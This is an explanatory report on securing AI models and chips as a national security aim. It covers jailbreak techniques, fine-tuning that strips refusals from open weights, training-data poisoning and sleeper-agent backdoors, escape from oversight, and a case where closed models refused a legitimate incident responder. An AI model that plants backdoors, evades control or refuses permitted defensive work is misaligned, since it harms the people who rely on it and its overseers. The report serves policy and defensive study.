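# Making AI models controllable, robust and tamper-resistant as a national security objective

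## What it means to secure an AI model, and against whom

AI security is the protection of AI models against misuse, manipulation and loss of control. Since 2025, several governments and the strategists who advise them have treated it as a national security objective, alongside keeping advanced chips from unauthorised users and preventing leaks of research secrets. A model's rightful operator should be able to correct or stop it. The model should keep working under attack, and nobody should be able to easily remove its protections or use it to cause mass harm. How far engineers can achieve this depends on what the model consists of and who has a copy.

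### Weights, training and release

A present-day AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers, with connections from one layer to the next. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine the model's output for any given input. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. The network produces an output for an example, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

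The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by an international team of experts, divides the training of a model into two main stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model for use, partly through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

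Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of that, and the procedure is the same whatever its purpose. A hospital can fine-tune a model on X-ray images, and a developer can fine-tune it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Someone else can then fine-tune it on examples of compliance, making it refuse less often. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse protective techniques in open-weight models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets has also weakened a model's safety training unintentionally.

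Because altering a model is so much cheaper than making one, security depends heavily on who can access the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer runs the training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download, run and change. Open release lets outside researchers study the model, users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and groups with little money adapt the model to a minority language or a medical specialty. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the top closed models.

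A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. It could publish a corrected version, but each user would have to choose to install it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find the file elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that what the developer does before release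 therefore matters even more.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Developers have four main ways of stopping a model from helping with serious harm. They can train it to refuse certain requests during post-training. They can try to remove the ability itself, either by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by later running an "unlearning" procedure meant to suppress what the model has learned. They can add filters, which are separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns, and block what looks harmful. They can also check customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. This ties an account to a known person or organisation, so the developer can limit sensitive uses and shut out a customer who abuses the service.

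A model's tendency to refuse requests and its lack of certain knowledge are properties of its weights, so every copy has them. Filters and identity checks belong to the service around the model. Someone who runs the model on a private machine can leave the filter off, as Casper and colleagues observe, and has no account to check.

### One model and five threats

Suppose a company trains a language model, Alder, on enough biology data to be useful in a virus laboratory. It offers Alder as an online service, and a hospital group, a bank and the defence ministry of an allied country come to depend on it.

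The most likely attacker is an ordinary customer who wants help with a pathogen. This customer has no access to the weights and can only send prompts, so the attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bengio and colleagues give examples: a request in Morse code, a request in a language that is rare in the training data, or a question about how to hot-wire a car, split into two harmless-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Most leading models now resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones, and one public exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. All four kinds of safeguard apply to this attacker. Alder may refuse, it may lack the knowledge, a filter may catch what Alder fails to refuse, and the company can close the account. None of these safeguards has to be perfect as long as they fail on different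 inputs.

A year later the company publishes Alder's weights. Someone downloads them and fine-tunes the refusals away. This is tampering, which *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines as changing a model's weights or its internal representations, the signals that pass between its layers. If the company sold fine-tuning as a service, it could intervene during the process or repair the model afterwards, but here it can do neither. It also can't apply filters or identity checks, so the only safeguards left are those it built into the weights before release. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

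Now suppose instead that the company never published the weights and a thief copied them from its servers. The thief can do everything the downloader could. The company's position is worse, though, because a developer that plans a closed service has good reason to put its effort into filters and account checks, which stay behind on its servers. Ordinary security, such as access controls, vetted staff and hardened data centres, is therefore the most important safeguard against theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND set out what it would take to hold off a range of attackers, and warned that enough security might need large investments starting immediately. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. But they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced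 attackers, and a spy service that stole weights would not announce it, so the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the defences are good.

A saboteur acts earlier, while Alder is still in training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests. Subversion can hide. In a scenario of theirs, foreign agents seed public code collections with poisoned examples, and the resulting coding model writes exploitable flaws only when it meets signs of American software. The method has a small precedent: in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past its safety training. Were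 Alder subverted in this way, the defence ministry could put perfectly innocent requests to it and receive compromised code. Refusals and identity checks do nothing about that, since the user has no harmful purpose, and a filter would need to recognise a subtle programming error as malicious. The remedies lie in checking training data, restricting who can change the training process, examining the finished model and watching what it does in use. (Bengio and colleagues use the word "tampering" for this secret interference during development, whereas Hossain and colleagues apply it to changes in a finished model.)

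In the last case, nothing is wrong with Alder, but the company or its home government changes the service or turns it off. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. None of the four safeguards would help Alder's hospital group and allied ministry in this case, but a second supplier or a copy of a capable model on their own hardware would. Because no one can recall an open-weight release, it protects customers against a distant supplier changing or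 withdrawing the service, but it is also a hazard if malicious people download it.

Traditional information security divides its work into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Banerjee and Aarne apply this scheme to AI. Thieves breach confidentiality, saboteurs breach integrity, and suppliers or states breach availability. Banerjee and Aarne judge that market incentives already protect availability well, because outages cost companies revenue. This is persuasive for breakdowns but much less so for government orders, which a company must obey even at a loss. The scheme also has no obvious place for customers who jailbreak a model or people who download a published one. Both use access that the developer gave them, and AI security is a separate subject partly because it has to deal with them.

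### Controllable, robust and tamper-resistant

A model is controllable if the people responsible for it can monitor it and correct it when needed, including by stopping it. It is robust if it maintains its performance in varied conditions, including under deliberate attack. Its tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by tampering while keeping the model useful. Official documents, including the American memorandum of June 2026, divide these concepts differently.

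A model can have one of these properties without the others. The company can switch off the closed version of Alder in a minute, but a clever prompt may get past its refusals, so it is controllable without being robust. If Alder withstood every hostile prompt but lost its refusals after an afternoon of fine-tuning, it would be robust to jailbreaks but not tamper-resistant. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, regard such a model as fundamentally unsafe, however well it behaves in ordinary use.

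The same paper sets out four conditions for a tamper-resistant model, the last of them optional. The first is resistance, which is strong if the model's harmfulness never exceeds the level the defender will accept, however many steps of harmful fine-tuning the attacker runs. Resistance is weak if harmfulness exceeds that level only after more steps than the attacker has the resources to run. The defence should also leave performance on harmless tasks about the same (stability) and hold against harmful examples that the defender never saw (generalisation). Finally, the model should still learn harmless new tasks about as fast as an undefended one (trainability). Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional because a model that nobody can retrain is safe from harmful retraining, but they note that users who only wanted to adapt such a model would then have an incentive to break its defence.

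In practice the goal is weak resistance. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) analyses that difficulty mathematically. Fine-tuning moves downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error on the attacker's examples. Earlier work tried to slow the descent by giving the surface a large condition number κ, the ratio of its sharpest curvature to its gentlest. By a classical result, after *t* steps the attacker's squared distance from the lowest point is at most (1 − 1/κ)^*t* times its starting value, a limit that shrinks very slowly when κ is large. But this is only an upper limit, and the attacker may get there much sooner, particularly where the slope is steep. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also flatten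 the surface around the released weights, so that each step of harmful fine-tuning gains little. Their proofs assume a simple bowl-shaped surface, which a large neural network does not have, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In these, the method made harmful fine-tuning harder while "largely" preserving general usefulness and the ability to learn harmless tasks.

Tamper resistance can conflict with control. Owners usually correct a model by retraining it, which adjusts the weights with the same algorithm an attacker would use. A defence can try to distinguish the two by the content of the training examples, but owners cannot know in advance which corrections they will need. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses the term "structural incorrigibility" for the extreme case in agents that modify themselves, where the system has hardened so far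 that human correction no longer changes how it makes decisions, even without hostile intent on its part. Tamper resistance can also help a saboteur by preserving planted behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which planted "sleeper agent" behaviour survived several kinds of later safety training.

A better goal is a model that accepts changes from its owner and resists them from everyone else. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) is about giving AI agents goals that let people change them through designated channels, to fix errors or shut the agent down. Rosati and colleagues mention cryptographic schemes in which nobody can modify the weights without authorisation. For a closed model, securing it this way mostly means guarding the servers, and the developer can keep an unhardened copy to build the next version from. A ministry that downloads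 a hardened model and runs it on its own machines doesn't have an unhardened copy.

### Securing AI and using AI for defence

Securing AI systems is different from using AI in cyber defence, though official documents often treat the two together. NIST, the American standards institute, separates them in its Cyber AI Profile, guidance for organisations issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems themselves. "Defend" covers using AI to protect computer networks, for instance by detecting threats or automating incident response, and "Thwart" covers protecting against attackers who use AI. Alder's refusals and the locks on its data centre belong under "Secure". A bank's use of Alder to search its network logs for intruders belongs under "Defend", and the bank could do this even if the model were badly secured.

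The two can even interfere with each other. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, by the security firm Elcomsoft, recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote that those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems during the analysis.

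## "Superintelligence Strategy": AI security beside compute security and information security

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents AI security as one of three ways to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, alongside controlling advanced chips and protecting secrets. Dan Hendrycks directs the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They published the paper in March 2025 to advise governments on the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. But much of the chapter on nonproliferation concerns abilities that models were already acquiring, such as expert knowledge of viruses.

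### Deterring states and disarming terrorists

The plan treats governments differently from terrorists because governments have cities, industries and data centres they don't want to lose, so threats can restrain them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to hold one another back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's project. They have less faith in threats against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, because these are harder to predict. The alternative is to limit what rogue actors can do.

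"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, but it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. The paper argues that a similar group could do far more damage if an AI model explained how to design a pathogen, where to get the materials and how to spread the result. It notes that some leading models without bioweapons safeguards already score above experts on many virology tests. Such scores are evidence of knowledge, but a group would still need the practical skill to grow and release the pathogen, which a written test doesn't measure.

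Restricting a technology also denies it to defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that governments should let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they call the choice debatable. Under this rule they favour restriction in biology, because a pathogen multiplies while scientists are still looking for a cure. They say the same of power and water systems, whose operators may run software with known flaws for years because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. But they accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient, so in computing the balance between attackers and defenders depends on the target. Restrictions can also hinder defenders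 directly, as Hugging Face's staff found when closed models refused to help them analyse a break-in. The case for limiting access is therefore stronger for virology than for hacking.

### The three levers

A terrorist group could train a dangerous model, obtain the weights of someone else's model, or get help from a public AI service. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes safeguards against each route, modelled on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

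| Lever | What it protects | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Advanced AI chips, against smuggling | Export controls on enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons |
| Information security | Model weights and research ideas, against theft and leaks | Secrecy and staff vetting in weapons research |
| AI security | Working models, against misuse and loss of control | Safety systems and customer screening in hazardous industries |

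Compute security matters because computing power largely determines what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation developers put into a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can count them. "Superintelligence Strategy" aims to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, inspectors would check the chips on site against the records, and the chips themselves could report their location or lock if someone moved them without permission.

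For information security, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that AI companies give access to model weights only to staff who need it and watch for disloyal insiders, while governments help them check recruits' backgrounds. States could also agree never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. More unusually, the paper suggests that companies announce they have put backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have, so that a thief couldn't trust the stolen model. The announcement would give honest customers the same reason to doubt the model.

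### What AI security includes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI security as "safeguards that make AI models controllable and reliable." They cite precedents from industries that handle dangerous materials. DNA synthesis companies screen their customers to avoid making pathogens for them, and some chemical plants automatically inject a neutraliser if someone extracts a hazardous substance without authorisation.

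The first protections are refusal training and filters. Developers can also build in circuit breakers, which interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these layers, together with monitoring and identity checks, to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a harmful request has to pass through a hole in every slice. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one request in a thousand would get through. Real layers are less independent, because an unusual encoding that hides a request from a filter may also get it past the model's refusal training. As evidence that layering works, the paper cites systems that resisted tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. That would stop most amateurs, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who can automate the attempts or copy a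 published method.

Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes know-your-customer checks, so that a virologist who shows a genuine need can get help that the model withholds from others. New anonymous accounts would face the full safeguards, and the developer could lift them for enterprise customers. The developer could also ban anyone who tries to jailbreak the model, and that person would have to pass the checks under a false identity to return. This makes privileged accounts worth stealing, because anyone who takes over an enterprise login reaches a model with fewer protections. Employees of the enterprise would have the same access.

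Developers can't fully test their own safeguards, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge about weapons of mass destruction secret. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want mandatory government tests. Officials would check whether a model could help a non-expert make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or make the work much easier for an expert. Automated tests are faster and easier to repeat, but they consider manual tests sufficient for judging the risk.

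"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests holding developers liable for harm rather than licensing AI models the way governments license nuclear plants, since good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. If someone used a model to cause serious harm, the law would presume the developer partly responsible. A developer that expected to pay would have a reason to keep improving its safeguards without an official telling it how. Liability works less well for the disasters that most worry Hendrycks and colleagues. No company could pay for a pandemic, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a developer, the prospect of greater harm gives it no further incentive. A court would also have to establish which model the attackers used, which may be impossible if they ran it on a private machine.

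Mandatory testing partly reopens the question of licensing, because a test that a model must pass before it can be sold is in effect a licence. If models that fail can still be sold, the policy has to rely mainly on liability. American policy seems to have moved towards licensing since the paper appeared. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a Trump administration framework a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. As of October 2026 the government had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

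In the paper, AI security also includes preventing loss of control, where an AI system escapes meaningful human oversight. Developers can reward the behaviour they want in training and also adjust a model's internal signals directly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this gives reasonable but imperfect control over individual models. They are much less confident about controlling large numbers of AI systems that do AI research on their own. They suggest cutting these systems off from outside networks, monitoring them continuously and having people review their work. These measures take time and computing power, so states in a race would be tempted to skimp on them.

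As in the Alder case, filters, identity checks and refusals offer little protection once someone else has the weights. Circuit breakers are built into the model and are copied with it, but the chapter gives no evidence that they survive fine-tuning. For open-weight models, it proposes the agreement not to release the most dangerous ones. It offers no method for making a released model keep its safeguards, so AI security in this plan depends heavily on information security.

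### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now everywhere in policy debates, as Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, but people use them to support different policies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same history to argue against such a programme, because they expect China to sabotage it or respond with force. The useful question is which features of nuclear control also apply to AI.

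Rivals may have interests in common. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped contain the danger from unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States could similarly encourage China to keep track of its AI chips, because neither country gains if terrorists acquire them.

The comparison is much weaker for weights. A quantity of uranium can be in only one place, its theft leaves a gap that an inventory can reveal, and a bomb uses it up. Copying a file of weights leaves the original untouched, and the copy can be copied again any number of times at almost no cost. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general and improvable technology. RAND notes that a leading model takes up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying from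 the developer's servers easier to detect or prevent. The file's size no longer helps once a copy is out. RAND counts at least one permanent leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A thief also avoids training, the most expensive step. RAND's 2024 report gives training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that someone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Chip controls are therefore a serious obstacle to a group that wants to train a leading model, but a much smaller obstacle to a group that wants to run a model it has stolen or downloaded.

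That obstacle is also shrinking. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price drops fastest at first, by about 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also suggest that some of the early fall may come from competition ending a brief period of premium pricing.

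Those are prices for running a model, but chip controls mainly aim to limit training. Training costs are falling too, though more slowly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that better methods halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 440 of the same chips in three years. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. A government that tracks only high-end chips would miss these models.

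Chip controls are therefore most useful against the newest and most demanding abilities, and become less effective against each ability as it ages. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but want it to give governments time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The figures on cost suggest that governments would have to start early, since for many abilities the controls may gain them a few years at most.

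### How well to guard the weights

RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by leading state hacking services, and Level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable of those services.

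Many of the early steps are ordinary good practice, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. RAND thought companies could take most of its urgent measures within about a year. The highest security level requires completely isolated networks, new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. In 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and estimated that the missing measures might take five years to develop and deploy.

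Hendrycks and colleagues want companies' security to be good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak weights out of conviction, which corresponds roughly to Level 3. They don't think companies should try to hold off a superpower, because that would take years of extreme effort and drive away the people who make American companies competitive. At most of these companies, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Those who remained would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry less about a rival superpower having stolen weights than about a public release, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons.

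The work of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives some support to the argument about cost. They extend the five levels from weights to research ideas, which are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. At the two highest levels, companies might need shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Protecting ideas is likely to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can at least keep weights in one place.

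Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues for protection against states in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, mainly because companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a successful attack. If a foreign government planted a backdoor for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would be unaffected. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that didn't. Nevo therefore proposes a two-to-three-year national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and joint operations such as quarterly mock attacks by American intelligence agencies. No existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states, and building such facilities at full scale would cost tens of billions of dollars.

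Nevo's aim is "optionality", meaning that the government and companies would have the tools ready in case a model turned out to be strategically important. Companies would not be asked to lock everything down at once, which partly answers the objection about lost talent. Small pilot centres would run finished models rather than train new ones, and could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) similarly points out that secure data centres take years to build, while AI models improve in months.

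The two sides also worry about different threats from states. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly that a superpower will copy a model, and *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that China could quickly adapt stolen American models to its own ends. Nevo also wants protection against secret changes and sabotage. If Alder, the imaginary model of the previous section, ran in an allied defence ministry, a foreign intelligence service that altered its weights could do more damage than one that copied them. Security good enough to prevent this would make it harder for rivals to disable each other's AI projects, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to deter one another. They want states to spare data centres that only run everyday services, but a company may use the same systems to train its next model and serve its customers. A government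 that relies on commercial models for defence therefore has a stronger reason to want Level 5 than their paper allows for.

Companies may not reach that level on their own. Advocates of light regulation reply, according to War on the Rocks, that firms already have strong incentives to act responsibly. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that the security of leading AI companies is a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), draws on seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, to compare four ways of raising standards. It rates mandatory standards enforced by the government as the most capable of defending against states, but also the most burdensome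 for industry. The other three, which are conditions on government contracts, certification by industry and voluntary cooperation, would be less burdensome but also less protective.

Some companies may not yet meet even the lower target that Hendrycks and colleagues set. Companies don't publish their security levels, but a speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 or moving into Level 3. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, a level that would not stop a crime syndicate or an insider. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that in July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Hacktron reached the company's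 internal code and proposed a harmless change as proof.

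## Compute security: AI chips that report where they are

Compute security, one of the three levers in "Superintelligence Strategy", depends on knowing where advanced AI chips are after their maker sells them. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, but a company in Singapore or Malaysia can legally buy a server and ship it there, and American officials may never find out. Location verification checks remotely where a chip is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip's response time limits how far away it can be. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make the government require this or some other check on advanced chips sold abroad.

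### The evidence on smuggling

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had never before acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The admission is credible because Nvidia had strong reasons to avoid making it, but it does not establish how many chips have been smuggled.

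Senators asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Since Nvidia couldn't complete its inspections, the lack of proof does little to clear Megaspeed. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a federal indictment alleges that the company helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

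In another case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to an NBC report that the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) relayed in Chinese. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia earned about as much, $2.4 billion, from one quarter's sales of less advanced chips in China. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. That is a rough guess based on unproven charges, but a developer with 60,000 advanced chips in one place could train a very large model.

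### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, placed no requirements on chipmakers but recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices "explore" location verification with the industry, to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". The plan also called for Commerce to work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers were diverting chips. The department could then make more checks on buyers in high-risk countries, especially those where it had no export control officer.

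The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress had introduced two months earlier, would make security mechanisms mandatory for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

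The broad definition of a mechanism covers software, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the buyer's site are enough to qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and "pings" (signals that reveal a chip's location). Commerce would choose among them, so it could meet its obligation without any chip reporting its location. Faisal's December summary of the bill mentions location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that negotiators kept this choice.

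Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can hide the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors visit at short notice. Pings are harder to prepare for, because a computer can send them at any hour. But the March text limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, so a chipmaker that wanted to avoid pings would have a reason to argue that pings don't yet work.

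The bill is now part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and The Business Times reported the next day that Congress was on track to pass it within days. If the bill becomes law in December with the March deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

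### Working out a location from signal delay

A location check by signal delay has four steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip's key could have produced. Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance.
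4. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the round trip takes 6 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 3 milliseconds travelling in each direction. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since the chip needed some of that time to sign the number and cables rarely run straight. The chip cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

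A determined owner might use radio or laser links, which are faster than fibre because their signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. This raises the limit in the example to 900 km, which still rules out China. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer, because nothing travels faster than light.

The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China. A busy network can add more delay than that. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, because each reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the research centre CSET puts the accuracy of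 location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Hainan, but not which warehouse it is in within a city.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply, such as one that takes 40 milliseconds, could come from a chip in China or from one in Singapore on a congested network. A missing reply is also inconclusive, because the owner may have unplugged the chip for repairs. Officials can treat slow or missing replies as a reason to inspect, but they would need other evidence to accuse anyone of smuggling.

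The proof also assumes that the secret key is still inside the chip. If someone extracted the key and put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer could answer the pings while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass any location check because they are where their owners are supposed to keep them.

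The Commerce Department dealt with remote use separately, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an overseas data centre now needs an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points that the department already uses to rate chips, the limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who the customers are, and Nvidia has reportedly begun to require customer lists from "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent out computing power, before it allocates chips to them.

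### What exists and what remains a proposal

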